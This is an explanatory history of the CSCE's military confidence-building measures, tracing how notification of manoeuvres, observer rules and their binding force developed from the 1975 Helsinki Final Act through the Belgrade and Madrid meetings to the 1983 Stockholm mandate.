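# How the CSCE's military confidence-building measures hardened, from the Helsinki Final Act to the Vienna Document

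## What was the CSCE, and what is a confidence-building measure?

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was a negotiation among the states of a divided Europe, the United States and Canada. It opened in Helsinki in July 1973, moved to Geneva for nearly two years of drafting, and ended its first round on 1 August 1975, when 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. The conference kept meeting through the rest of the Cold War and was renamed the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995.

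A few pages of the Final Act dealt with armies. The states agreed to tell one another in advance about their largest military manoeuvres and to invite observers to some of them. Diplomats called such commitments confidence-building measures (CBMs), meaning steps that make military activity more open or predictable without cutting forces.

### The exercise that might be an attack

From across a border, a large military exercise looks much like the first days of an invasion. Units leave barracks, columns move up, and headquarters go into the field. An observer can see the movement but not the orders behind it. Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel and former military adviser to Germany's mission to the OSCE, writes in an article for the OSCE that the first CSCE measures responded to governments' fear that an opponent could use its regular large exercises to launch a surprise attack or prepare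 a broad offensive at short notice.

A government watching another state's troops can make two mistakes. It may dismiss preparations for an attack as an exercise and lose days in which it could have readied its defence. Or it may mistake an exercise for preparations and mobilise, which then alarms the other side. The negotiators of 1975 were concerned with the second mistake when they wrote of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities", especially where states lack clear and timely information. Their full text is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)* (1975). Western governments also complained that Soviet forces manoeuvred to intimidate. NATO's once-confidential *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) lists Soviet military pressure on other European states and the ambiguity of Soviet military activity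 as the major sources of instability in Europe.

Advance notice of military exercises makes preparations for an attack easier to recognize, although it cannot prevent one. Once every state announces its large exercises weeks ahead, with their size, place, dates and purpose, a large unannounced force is a warning, and so is a force twice its announced size. A government with nothing to hide gives up little by taking part, while one preparing for war must either give false notice or give none. Other states can recognize these warnings only if they can compare the notices with what happens on the ground, and in 1975 they had few agreed means of doing so.

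### Thirty-five states and a rule of consensus

Every European state except Albania took part. Fifteen of the 35 participants belonged to NATO and seven to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The other thirteen, usually called the neutral and non-aligned states, belonged to neither. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Yugoslavia were the most influential of these, but the group also included Malta, San Marino and the Holy See.

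The CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973) set the rules before the conference opened. States would take part as sovereign equals and "outside military alliances". They would decide by consensus, without voting. The rules define consensus as the absence of any objection that a representative presents as an obstacle to the decision. A government with doubts could let a text pass, either silently or with a formal reservation entered beside it. Any government could also block a decision by objecting, so Malta, which paid 0.2 per cent of the conference's costs, had the same power to block as the Soviet Union and the United States, which each paid 8.8 per cent.

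Under the consensus rule, no majority could force inspectors on an unwilling Soviet Union, so every stricter military measure had to wait until Moscow and the 34 other governments agreed to it. The rule also prevented any government from loosening an agreed text by itself. States formally took part "outside military alliances", but the alliances still mattered in the negotiations. The NATO study of 1979 describes co-ordination among Western delegations as "excellent" at the first follow-up meeting, in Belgrade, where they worked from a common document.

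The agenda was divided into three "baskets". The first covered security, including ten principles for relations between states and the confidence-building measures. The second covered economics, science, technology and the environment, and the third covered contacts between people, information, culture and education. A further item, which the American briefing counts as a fourth basket, dealt with what should happen after the conference. Under it, states promised to hold later meetings to review how they had kept their commitments.

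### What Moscow and the West came for

The idea of a conference was largely Soviet. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed an all-European security treaty in 1954, with the United States only as an observer, and Moscow and its allies kept returning to the proposal until 1969. According to *The Helsinki Final Act*, a short historical sketch from Security and Human Rights Monitor, the Warsaw Pact saw a conference as a way to preserve the status quo in Europe, and NATO countries opposed it for that reason.

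NATO governments eventually agreed to the conference, but set conditions. The historical note in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) lists them: the United States and Canada would be full participants, human rights and human contacts would be on the agenda, the four powers responsible for Berlin would settle its status peacefully, and separate talks would open on reducing forces in Central Europe. Meanwhile, Finland carried messages between the capitals and offered to host. The four powers signed their Berlin agreement in September 1971, it took effect the following June, and preparatory talks for the CSCE began in Helsinki in November 1972.

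According to the American briefing in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Soviet delegates treated the ten principles as the centre of the conference, and the inviolability of frontiers as the most important of them. Western delegations accepted that principle but made clear that they were not formally recognising the existing borders. West Germany, with allied support, secured a sentence allowing borders to change by peaceful means. The third basket reached the agenda only because the United States, its allies and the neutral states pressed for it. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted heads of state and government to sign at the closing ceremony, but Western governments refused to settle the level of the meeting until the drafting had produced results they could accept.

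The confidence-building measures were a minor part of a much larger bargain, in which Moscow wanted a signed text badly enough to make concessions in other baskets. The briefing describes the measures as "modest but significant".

### From Open Skies to the agenda of 1973

The idea was about twenty years old by then. In 1955 the United States proposed "Open Skies", under which it and the Soviet Union would exchange data on their military forces and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Other ideas of the 1950s and 1960s included fixed observation posts, mobile observer teams, exchanges of military missions and notice of manoeuvres. Officials in the 1960s were concerned about war by accident, by miscalculation, through a failure of communications, or by surprise attack.

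In NATO's *List of Issues for Possible Negotiation with the East* (1969), a committee of senior officials sorted possible subjects by how ready they were for talks. Those fit for early negotiation included exchanges of observers at manoeuvres, observation posts, advance notice of movements and manoeuvres, and an East–West study of inspection methods. A ban on manoeuvres near borders needed more study. The committee also remarked that disagreement over adequate verification had been one of the main obstacles to disarmament, and that suspicion of verification was partly psychological.

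The ministers moved more slowly than their officials. Hansard's *Final Communique* records that in December 1971 they said only that a European conference should deal "in a suitable manner" with reducing the dangers of military confrontation. They were more definite at Bonn in May 1972, when they agreed to preparatory talks and asked that the conference examine "certain military measures" to strengthen confidence (NATO, 1972). In December, after the talks had begun, NATO (1972) repeated this aim in a paragraph that also covered freer movement of people and ideas.

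According to the NATO study of 1979, the Allies wanted concrete measures mainly for political reasons. Without such measures, the security part of the agenda would have been purely declaratory. Concrete measures would tie talk about security to actual armies, counter Soviet propaganda, and strengthen the independence of East European and some neutral countries. The study describes the specifically military objectives as subordinate to these political ones. It adds that the measures were not to hamper NATO's plans for reinforcing Europe, and that the Allies had to be able to check compliance "without onerous requirement for verification".

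NATO governments also kept constraining provisions out of their proposals. A constraining provision forbids or limits an activity, while a notification rule only requires a state to announce it. The study's general definition of a CBM covers both kinds, and Warsaw Pact governments never accepted the Allies' wish to separate them. Soviet secrecy was real in this period, but NATO governments also wanted measures that would not bind their own forces very tightly, so the usual picture of an open West pressing a secretive East is only partly right.

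The sources differ somewhat on who pushed hardest for the measures. NATO's study credits the Allies with the initiative, while the American briefing of July 1975 says the smaller European countries urged them. Both accounts can be true, since several of the smaller countries were NATO members, but the briefing suggests that the US government did not see the measures as its own cause.

In June 1973 all the participants in the preparatory talks accepted a compromise. The conference's security committee was to submit proposals on giving notice of major manoeuvres and on exchanging observers. It was only to "study the question" of giving notice of major troop movements, a measure that would have reached well beyond exercises, and report its conclusions.

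### A promise that is not a treaty

After governments sign a treaty, each state normally ratifies it (in many countries after a vote in parliament), the treaty enters into force, and the parties register it with the United Nations under Article 102 of the UN Charter. The CSCE states deliberately stopped after signing the Final Act. They asked Finland to send it to the UN Secretary-General for circulation, and stated in the same sentence that the text was "not eligible for registration".

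Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, treat that clause as the best-known case of states expressly refusing to create a legal obligation. They also explain what an injured state loses without one. A government that breaks a treaty is legally responsible, even without proof of intent. It owes reparation, if possible by restoring what it damaged, otherwise by payment or apology. The injured state may use any dispute procedure both sides have accepted and may take proportionate countermeasures. If the text is not legally binding, the injured state has no legal right to any of this, but it can still complain, hold the other government to its word and resort to political remedies.

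A promise of this second kind is politically binding when governments make it as a firm commitment. If a government breaks it, the other governments decide the consequences. They can raise the breach at the next review meeting, withhold something the offender wants, or treat a missing notification as evidence of bad intent. These consequences can be serious, but they depend on how much the offender needs goodwill, and a government that has already decided on war may not care about them.

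The contrast with treaties is easy to overstate, at least in arms control, because most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether legal form makes much difference to behaviour where no court or agency enforces it. They observe, however, that governments take great care over legal form when drafting, which suggests that governments think it matters.

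### How to tell whether a measure has hardened

Legal status alone cannot show how the measures hardened, because it did not change. The same article offers a more useful framework, dividing "legalization" into three properties that each vary by degree and can change independently.

- **Obligation** is how firmly a rule binds. It runs from an express denial of any legal intent, through recommendations and conditional duties, to an unconditional legal duty.
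- **Precision** is how clearly a rule states what a state must do in given circumstances, and so how little room it leaves for a convenient reading.
- **Delegation** is how much authority states hand to third parties, such as courts or international agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make new rules.

Abbott and colleagues rate the Final Act low on obligation and delegation. They rate its precision high in their table but call it "moderately precise" in their text, which seems more accurate for a document with such mixed contents. They rate American–Soviet arms control treaties high on obligation and precision but also low on delegation, so the CSCE's weak delegation was normal in this field.

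The obligation scale needs finer gradations at its lower end to be useful for the CSCE. Under the article's definition, every CSCE text ranks near the bottom because none is law. But governments saw a real difference between measures they accepted on a "voluntary basis" in 1975 and measures they declared politically binding, as the 1983 Madrid mandate required. Even within the Final Act, states "will" give notification in some cases and only "may" in others.

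Verification, meaning how well other states can check compliance, needs a separate scale from precision and delegation. A precisely worded rule may be impossible to check from outside. CSCE inspectors work for other participating governments rather than an independent agency, so a measure can score high on verification even when third parties have almost no role in it.

A rule can also cover more exercises without becoming firmer. This happens, for example, when states lower the number of troops at which they must announce an exercise.

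Between 1975 and 2011 the CSCE measures rose on obligation, precision and verification, while delegation stayed low. They never became a treaty.

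## What did the 1975 Final Act ask of states, and what did they do?

The confidence-building measures take up little more than two pages of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975). The 35 states promised, in fairly exact terms, to announce their largest manoeuvres, but they remained mostly free to decide whether to invite observers or announce smaller exercises and troop movements. No state gained a right to check what another had announced.

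### What the clauses required

States had to give notice of manoeuvres "exceeding a total of 25,000 troops", including amphibious and airborne troops, whether or not ships or aircraft also took part. Purely naval or air exercises of any size were exempt. On a strict reading, so was a manoeuvre with exactly 25,000 troops, although Richter's article for the OSCE gives the threshold as "25,000 or more".

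The Final Act asked most governments to give notice of manoeuvres anywhere on their European territory and in the adjoining sea area and air space. States whose territory extended beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union and Turkey, had to give notice only of manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of a frontier shared with or facing another European participant. Soviet forces could therefore train around Moscow in any number without telling anyone. Even within the 250-kilometre strip, no notice was required for any part that also bordered a non-European state outside the conference, which exempted at least part of the Soviet Caucasus.

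Governments had to give notice of a manoeuvre at least 21 days before it started. If they arranged one at shorter notice, they had to announce it at the "earliest possible opportunity" before it began, with no minimum notice period. The notice gave the manoeuvre's name (if it had one), its general purpose, the states taking part, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates. States promised further detail only "if possible", mainly about which components were taking part and for how long, and they did not have to name their divisions or report how many tanks they were using.

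The remaining measures were much looser. States "will invite" one another's observers, but "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", and the host decided how many could come and under what conditions. Since no clause linked observers to notification, a government could announce a manoeuvre and invite nobody. States "may" notify others, especially nearby countries, of smaller manoeuvres, and "may, at their own discretion", give notice of major troop movements, a subject they promised to consider further. At the end of the section, they acknowledged that experience "could lead to developing and enlarging" the measures, which later gave governments a basis for asking for more.

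### "Will notify", on a "voluntary basis"

Even the firmest clause, that the states "will notify" their major manoeuvres, was voluntary. In the preamble just above it, each state accepts a responsibility to carry out the measure, but the states then recognise that it "rests upon a voluntary basis".

Governments could read these lines in two ways. The words "will" and "responsibility" suggested that each state had made its free choice in 1975 and from then on owed notice of every manoeuvre, while "voluntary" suggested that it could choose afresh each time. The negotiators left this ambiguity unresolved. The US State Department's *CSCE/CBM's* (1977), a secret paper on Soviet policy that Washington shared with its allies, says that all the measures were voluntary but some appeared less voluntary than others.

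According to the same paper, the United States, like Moscow, preferred the soft wording. But in a July 1975 briefing, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, officials in Washington predicted that people would generally see the text as having considerable moral and political force, because high-level representatives had solemnly signed it after careful negotiation.

So a government that gave no notice would face criticism, but it could defend itself by quoting the text. As early as October 1975, a writer in the Soviet weekly *New Times* acknowledged the value of the measures but stressed that none of them required automatic implementation.

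### Where the compromise fell

According to Hakkarainen's *A State of Peace in Europe*, more than 400 delegates gathered in Geneva in September 1973 to negotiate the Final Act, including its security clauses. They stayed for almost two years and held 2,341 official meetings on all the subjects of the conference.

According to the US State Department, Moscow would have preferred to keep specific military measures off the agenda. It came to see them as necessary for a Final Act, then bargained hard over details to keep its obligations small. For a time Soviet delegates disputed that the measures should have their own section. When others proposed 60 days' notice of major manoeuvres, they answered that five would be adequate. The final figure was 21 days, much closer to the Soviet proposal.

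The geography also followed Soviet thinking. According to the 1979 NATO study, Soviet delegates held during the talks that only neighbouring countries needed reassurance about a manoeuvre. A strip along the frontier fits that idea but does little to address the Western worry about surprise attack, since an attacker can gather forces far behind the border. By 1977 Western governments were asking for notice of manoeuvres above 10,000 troops, so the Act's threshold of 25,000 was probably higher than they had wanted. The Act left notice of troop movements to each state's discretion, the weakest wording in the section.

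Both superpowers wanted freedom of action, so the outcome was not simply a Soviet victory. Darilek (1998), in a handbook on confidence-building measures, writes that neither superpower genuinely welcomed the measures and that the neutral and non-aligned states championed them, partly because they resented being left out of the Vienna talks on force reductions. The American analysts of 1977 claimed the measures as "essentially an American invention". That may be true of the idea's origins, but it is hard to reconcile with Washington's own 1975 briefing, which credited the smaller European countries.

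### The first notices

In the first weeks after the signing, NATO governments announced two major and three smaller manoeuvres and invited observers to one of the major ones. The Soviet press at first treated this as proof that the system worked. On 15 September 1975, however, *Pravda* conceded that NATO had given proper notice but said this was irrelevant to whether such exercises suited the spirit of Helsinki. *Izvestiya* repeated the argument a week later.

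American analysts suspected that Soviet officials felt rushed and feared that, if NATO states announced small exercises and invited observers from the start, these practices might become expectations that Moscow had never accepted. The Soviet government was also divided. Its military advisers in Geneva had suspected that notification and observers were meant to help Western intelligence. In the last days of the negotiation, with the leadership anxious to finish, the diplomats apparently settled the matter without the advisers. The defence ministry then had to carry out a text it still distrusted, and it seems to have stalled until the end of the year.

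On Sunday 4 January 1976, exactly 21 days before the exercise began, the ministry called in foreign military attachés to announce Kavkaz, an army-corps exercise of "about 25,000 troops" in the Transcaucasus. The notice contained what the Final Act prescribed, but considerably less than Western governments had been supplying. Moscow invited observers from Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia. The hosts were courteous but showed them little that had to do with an actual manoeuvre. In June Moscow held Sever in the Leningrad military district, again with "about 25,000" men, and invited observers from Finland, East Germany, Norway, Poland and Sweden.

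The US State Department's analysts saw Kavkaz as a bargain between two ministries, in which the diplomats got an exercise to announce and the soldiers chose an unimportant one and ran everything themselves. The analysts also thought that both exercises might have involved substantially fewer than 25,000 troops, in which case Moscow may have announced them to improve its record. They found no evidence that Warsaw Pact states were shrinking exercises to stay below the threshold, a common charge in the Western press in 1975.

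American intelligence had good reason to look for such trimming, so its failure to find any is some evidence that there was none. The analysts' uncertainty about numbers is more troubling. A year after Kavkaz, the US government, with its satellites and attachés, could not tell whether the exercise had involved 25,000 men or far fewer. A small neutral country would have had even less information.

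### The count to early 1979

A February 1979 draft study by NATO's Political Committee covers the first three and a half years of practice under the Final Act. It groups Spain, which had not yet joined NATO, with the neutral and non-aligned states.

| Practice, August 1975 to February 1979 | NATO states | Warsaw Pact states | Neutral and non-aligned states, with Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave notice of manoeuvres above 25,000 troops | 13 of 13 | 9 of 9 | 1 |
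| Invited observers to these | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Gave notice of smaller manoeuvres | 15 | 2 | 7 |
| Gave notice of major troop movements | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NATO found that both sides had fully complied with the one firm duty, which was to give notice of major manoeuvres. The Soviet Union went slightly further in September 1978, when it announced a manoeuvre in the Caucasus, outside the area where it had to give notice. NATO's manoeuvres tended to be bigger. Several involved between 44,000 and 66,000 troops, and according to the study, only Western countries held exercises on a scale of 50,000 or 60,000 men.

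States acted differently wherever the Final Act left them a choice. NATO governments announced their major manoeuvres 21 to 34 days ahead and described the forces in some detail, including air and naval support. Warsaw Pact governments kept to the 21-day minimum and sent much less detailed notices. Of the Pact states, only Hungary announced any smaller manoeuvres, two of them in 1976. It announced the first one day ahead and the second on the day it began.

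NATO and the Warsaw Pact differed even more in how they treated observers. At some Allied manoeuvres, visitors had 40 hours of observation, with briefings, escorts and access to troops and headquarters. At many Pact manoeuvres, they had only a few hours and a poor briefing, could not move about freely, and saw demonstrations instead of the exercise itself. Until the second half of 1977, Pact governments also declined every invitation to NATO's manoeuvres, perhaps because attending would have seemed to endorse exercises that their propaganda attacked. The Soviet Union then accepted one, began inviting more countries to its own manoeuvres, and improved the facilities for observers somewhat. But it invited no observers to two large manoeuvres, one in East Germany in July 1978 and one held jointly with Czechoslovak forces in Czechoslovakia in February 1979.

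NATO states also restricted access to their manoeuvres in West Germany, admitting only observers already accredited in Bonn. According to the US State Department's own paper, the Soviet Union had no military attaché in Bonn when the first invitations went out, and Moscow was arguably more generous because it let its guests come from their home capitals.

Not every government outside the Pact was open about its manoeuvres either. Switzerland refused on security grounds to announce its smaller ones, and Finland had announced none. Within the Pact, Romania argued most loudly for stronger measures, yet it had neither announced a manoeuvre nor accepted an invitation to observe one. This broke no rule, since by NATO's count states had given notice of every manoeuvre above the threshold, but it gave other states little reason to trust Romania's support for stronger measures.

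All these figures come from an internal draft study that NATO governments used to prepare their case for future talks. Those governments could count only the Warsaw Pact manoeuvres their own intelligence had detected. The finding that the Pact kept the main rule is more credible because it did not help NATO's case. The complaints about observers deserve more caution, although the Swiss, who belonged to neither alliance, made the same criticism at the Belgrade meeting.

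### The exercises around Poland

Up to this point complying had been easy, since nobody expected an invasion in the Caucasus in January 1976. But in August 1980 strikes in Poland led to the creation of Solidarity, a trade union independent of the ruling party. Western governments feared a Soviet intervention until the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981. Warsaw Pact exercises had preceded the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, so large manoeuvres near Poland could serve as intimidation, preparation for an intervention, or both.

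Two exercises in 1981 attracted particular attention. Warsaw Pact forces held Soyuz-81 in and around Poland that spring, and the Soviet Union held the much larger Zapad-81 in September. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had violated its political commitment by leaving required information out of its notice for Zapad-81.

*The Stockholm Talks* (1983), an American policy paper that urges a hard line towards Moscow, makes the broader charge that Soviet forces held some of their large manoeuvres during the Polish crisis without proper notification. The paper does not name the manoeuvres or say whether the notices were missing or incomplete. The difference matters because even a late or partial notice alerts other governments to an upcoming large exercise, which they can then watch. Without any notice, they learn of it only from their own intelligence.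 The paper is also advocacy, so its charge is weaker evidence than a list of dates and troop numbers would be. It concedes, however, that Moscow generally followed the letter of the Helsinki measures.

Western governments had few ways to respond to a defective notice. They could ask Moscow for the missing facts, but no clause required it to answer. They could protest in public or raise the matter at the CSCE follow-up meeting then under way in Madrid. Some could watch by satellite, but most of the 35 states had no satellites. They could not send observers uninvited, and if Moscow did invite them, it would decide what they saw.

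The Soviet Union could have prepared to intervene in Poland without breaking the notification rule. Divisions moving towards the Polish border counted as a movement, which a government could choose whether to announce. Troops assembling more than 250 kilometres inside the Soviet frontier were outside the zone. Several exercises of 20,000 men could be held side by side, with each below the threshold. If Moscow claimed to have arranged an exercise at short notice, no fixed notice period applied. In its 1979 draft, before the Polish crisis, NATO's committee had judged that such modest measures could probably do little directly to resolve a crisis.

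### What voluntary notice achieved

Before 1975, the Soviet government did not have to explain to its neighbours why a corps was moving near their borders, and other governments could complain only about the exercise itself. The Final Act let them compare each notice of an exercise with an agreed list of contents and point out what was missing. The Reagan administration could not have made its complaint about Zapad-81 without that list.

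The Soviet Union had formally agreed that information about manoeuvres could prevent misunderstanding and reduce tension. American analysts thought this mattered more than its acceptance of any particular term. After the Communist Party congress of February 1976, Soviet leaders and newspapers began to advertise the country's compliance. In June, Leonid Brezhnev told a conference of European communist parties that his country announced exercises in border zones and invited neighbours to watch. By October he was calling the measures desirable and effective, and wrongly claiming that the Soviet Union had invented them.

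A government that boasts of keeping a promise makes it harder for itself to disown the promise later. But the US State Department's analysts offered a less hopeful explanation for the October statements. Brezhnev may have praised the measures to argue that they had worked and needed no strengthening.

The score of nine out of nine to 1979 is also weaker evidence of Soviet restraint than it seems. Nine manoeuvres in three and a half years is fewer than three a year, and the Pact governments could choose where to hold them and what to disclose. States kept the duty that came with a number, a deadline and the word "will", but used nearly all the freedom they had elsewhere. That probably supports precise drafting, but it is hard to tell from this evidence whether states kept the duty because it was precise or because it was easy to keep.

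By then, experience had exposed the text's weak points. The zone covered only a shallow strip inside the Soviet frontier. According to *The Stockholm Talks*, a zone reaching the Urals would extend ten times as far. The threshold applied to each manoeuvre separately, regardless of other activity alongside it, and the states did not lower it until 1986. No state had ever used the clause on movements. Observers depended heavily on their hosts, and according to the same American paper, Soviet officers sometimes gave them defective binoculars and kept them in prepared stands. When a government announced "about 25,000" men, other governments had no right to check the number on site.

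## How did the follow-up meetings produce a mandate for binding measures?

The Final Act promised follow-up meetings and stated that experience "could lead to developing and enlarging" its military measures. Governments that wanted stricter measures could therefore raise the weak clauses at a scheduled meeting, with every other participant present, and quote a text that Leonid Brezhnev had signed.

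Neither opening guaranteed a result. The states had scheduled only one meeting, in Belgrade in 1977. There they would settle arrangements for any others, including "the possibility of a new Conference", by consensus, so any one government could have ended the series by refusing to agree to another date.

### Belgrade, 1977–78

Western governments dealt with that danger at a preparatory meeting in the summer of 1977. According to Fry (1993), in *The Helsinki Process*, a history published by the US National Defense University, they got most of what they wanted in a book of procedures. The main meeting would review compliance and consider new proposals, and it could not adjourn until it had agreed on a concluding document and the time and place of the next meeting.

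The main meeting opened on 4 October. Delegates spent eight sessions reviewing the military measures, and NATO's 1979 draft study describes the review as almost exclusively a Western performance. Western delegates went through the measures one at a time, while most Eastern delegates stayed out of the discussion.

Western delegates based their proposals on the defects they had listed. They asked for notice of manoeuvres involving 10,000 or more troops, more detail in each notice, a code for the treatment of observers, and notice of major troop movements. Eastern delegates replied that the extra detail would serve Western intelligence, and that the code would infringe the host's right to decide whom to invite and how to receive them.

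The neutral and non-aligned states, acting as a formal group for the first time, submitted a similar text. It was vaguer about smaller manoeuvres because Switzerland refused to announce any below 18,000 troops. It also covered smaller manoeuvres held at the same time, close together and under one command, which would have made it harder to split a large exercise into several below the threshold. Western delegates objected that "close to each other" was too imprecise. They also feared that Moscow would use the provision against their own exercises, so NATO was partly responsible for leaving this loophole open.

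Romania wanted notice of troop movements and of air and naval manoeuvres near frontiers. It also proposed limits on multinational manoeuvres near frontiers and a ban on new foreign bases and troop deployments. Western governments were interested only in the notice of troop movements.

The Soviet "programme of action" moved away from these details and called for special consultations among all 35 states on four subjects: a treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons, a freeze on the membership of alliances, a ceiling on the size of manoeuvres, and an extension of the confidence-building measures to the southern Mediterranean. The ceiling, at 50,000 or 60,000 troops, would have constrained only Western armies. Even so, some Western delegations would have considered it in exchange for substantial Soviet concessions on notification and observers, while others refused to discuss it.

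After the Christmas recess, Moscow decided to accept no new proposals, and its allies, except Romania, defended that position. They argued that two years had given too little experience to justify extending the measures, that an extension would amend the Final Act, and that any development of the measures had to wait for progress in détente, the easing of tension between the blocs.

The argument from experience had some merit, since NATO conceded in its own study a year later that the Warsaw Pact's experience with the measures was only beginning. The claim about amendment was weaker, because the Final Act already allowed for "developing and enlarging" the measures. Waiting for détente reversed the purpose of the measures, because governments would have to trust one another before they could adopt steps meant to create trust.

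A dispute over human rights made compromise even harder. President Jimmy Carter had made human rights central to American foreign policy, and his chief delegate, the former Supreme Court justice Arthur Goldberg, spent months criticising the Soviet treatment of dissidents. The Soviet ambassador, Yuli Vorontsov, called this interference in his country's internal affairs and warned that it could break up the meeting. Several West European and neutral delegates thought the American approach put the whole process at risk.

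In the last weeks of the Belgrade meeting, Romania and Yugoslavia tried to secure at least some result by proposing a meeting of military experts. The Romanian delegate conceded so much that his formula hardly differed from Moscow's own plan for consultations, but the Soviet delegation still refused. Western governments did not back the idea either, because they held that experts would be useful only if the Belgrade meeting itself made progress on the measures. According to Fry, they also argued that a military working group without equivalent progress on human rights would unbalance the process.

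The states considered more than 90 proposals on all subjects and adopted none. Their short concluding document of March 1978 recorded that they disagreed about compliance and new proposals. It also scheduled the next meeting, to open in Madrid on 11 November 1980.

### The French proposal and the road to the Urals

On 25 January 1978, while the Belgrade meeting was still in session, the French government proposed a separate conference. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing set out the details at the United Nations in May. The 35 states would first negotiate confidence-building measures and then reduce conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals. According to Kosaka's article *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, which draws on British, French and American archives, France mainly wanted to correct the imbalance of conventional forces in Europe.

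France consulted the nine members of the European Communities before the whole of NATO. The Nine approved the phase on confidence-building measures but postponed a decision on moving to force reductions, the part of the plan that mattered most to France. The postponement gained the plan support, and the Nine endorsed the conference on 20 November 1979. NATO's ministers did the same a few weeks later.

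This plan was a better basis for a bargain than the Belgrade proposals. It gave the Soviet Union a large conference on European security with disarmament in its title, which was close to the special consultations it had requested. In exchange, the Soviet Union would have to accept a zone covering its territory as far as the Urals, whereas the Final Act's zone had extended only 250 kilometres inside the frontier.

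In February 1981, Brezhnev accepted the wider zone in principle, telling the Soviet party congress that the measures could cover the whole European part of the Soviet Union if Western states extended the zone correspondingly. But nearly all of NATO's European territory already lay inside the zone, so a matching extension could only cover the sea or territory across the Atlantic. At Madrid that summer, Soviet delegates demanded that the zone include North America.

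Fry calls this an extreme demand and blames it for wrecking the chance of an agreement before the summer recess. But it had some logic, because the United States and Canada were full participants with troops in Europe, and they were asking Moscow to open a vast part of its homeland while their own stayed exempt. Western governments saw the measures as a way to reduce the danger of surprise attack in Europe, which troops training in Kansas or Alberta did not pose.

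### Madrid, 1980–83

By the time the Madrid meeting opened, relations between the blocs were much worse than at Belgrade. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Moscow was also trying to shorten the review of compliance, and delegates spent nine weeks on an agenda and procedures they had expected to settle in two or three. They stopped the conference clock just before midnight on 10 November to gain time. At 11:45 the next night, the Spanish hosts opened the meeting without an agreed agenda. Three days later, the delegates accepted a compromise from four neutral and non-aligned governments. The West kept a separate period for reviewing compliance but gave up the rule that the meeting must schedule another.

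The review lasted until just before Christmas and dealt mostly with Afghanistan and human rights. As Warsaw Pact troops became more active near Poland, Western delegates began to call for measures that were mandatory, verifiable, militarily more significant and applicable to all of Europe. They did not mention Poland by name, but the exercises around it showed the limits of the Final Act's voluntary measures.

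France and Poland then submitted rival plans for a conference. The French plan called for a coherent set of confidence-building measures covering the area from the Atlantic to the Urals. The Polish plan, submitted on behalf of the Warsaw Pact, proposed a conference in Warsaw that would open in October 1981, start with new confidence-building measures, and then move on to arms and force reductions.

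The outgoing Carter administration sympathised with much of the French plan but did not want to commit its successor. Three weeks after Ronald Reagan took office, his administration backed the plan and insisted, with other Western governments, on human-rights commitments alongside it. By July 1981 delegates had tentatively agreed that the measures should be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, but they still disagreed over the zone they would cover and over human rights.

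The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want a conference. In December 1979 NATO had decided to station new American intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe, starting in late 1983. According to Kosaka, Soviet and East European governments hoped to use the conference to hinder the deployment, and preferred loose terms to avoid strict verification. West European governments wanted a conference too, partly to keep détente alive and partly to show the hundreds of thousands of anti-missile protesters that they were serious about arms control.

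During the summer recess of 1981, the neutral and non-aligned states worked on a draft concluding document that narrowed the differences on human rights and military security, and they submitted it in December. On 13 December the Polish government imposed martial law, which ended any hope of finishing before Christmas. When delegates returned in February 1982, Western foreign ministers came to Madrid to condemn the crackdown. Soviet delegates now wanted to negotiate on the December draft, but NATO's representatives sat silent in the drafting groups. On 12 March the delegations agreed to adjourn until November.

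Western governments had said they would resume negotiations only if Poland's rulers released interned trade unionists and political prisoners, talked to Solidarity and the Catholic Church, and lifted martial law. These conditions were still unmet in November, but Western governments resumed negotiations anyway and introduced amendments to the neutral draft. Brezhnev died the next day.

In March 1983 the neutral and non-aligned states produced a revised draft. It included some Western wording on trade unions, religion and journalists, but left out a Western demand for a meeting of experts on human contacts, such as family visits and emigration. The West accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation in April, and the East accepted it in May on condition that nobody changed it.

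Delegates now argued over a few words. Western delegates wanted both adjectives removed from a sentence about encouraging "genuine and positive efforts" to implement the Final Act, because Soviet officials denied that dissident monitoring groups were making any such efforts. The final text reads "genuine efforts". On 17 June the Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, proposed a compromise on the remaining differences that included the experts' meeting on human contacts. The Soviet Union unexpectedly dropped its opposition to the meeting, and by 15 July every state except Malta had agreed.

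Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. Delegates had settled the text more than six weeks earlier, so the only open question after the attack was whether governments would still adopt it. They adopted it on 9 September, after three days of speeches in which Western ministers condemned the Soviet Union while its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, defended the attack.

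Malta had meanwhile been using its veto to hold out for a special meeting on Mediterranean security, but it gave way on 6 September. The main reason was believed to be that the other 34 states had decided to go ahead without it, according to *The Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983), a report by the US Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which monitors compliance with the Final Act.

### What the mandate required

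The CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Madrid Meeting 1980* (1983) called a Conference on Confidence- and Security-building Measures and Disarmament in Europe, to open in Stockholm on 17 January 1984. It required the measures, now known as confidence- and security-building measures, to be "of military significance", "politically binding", subject to verification, and valid for "the whole of Europe".

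The mandate required measures to be "politically binding," whereas the 1975 Final Act had put them on a "voluntary basis." A government could not claim to have met the mandate by offering a measure that each state was free to ignore.

The requirement that measures be militarily significant was much vaguer, since the text contained no troop numbers or notice periods, but it gave Western delegates grounds to object to general declarations of peaceful intent. The states also promised "adequate forms of verification which correspond to their content". This went much further than the Final Act, but the text did not mention inspections, and Moscow could argue that observers or satellites were "adequate".

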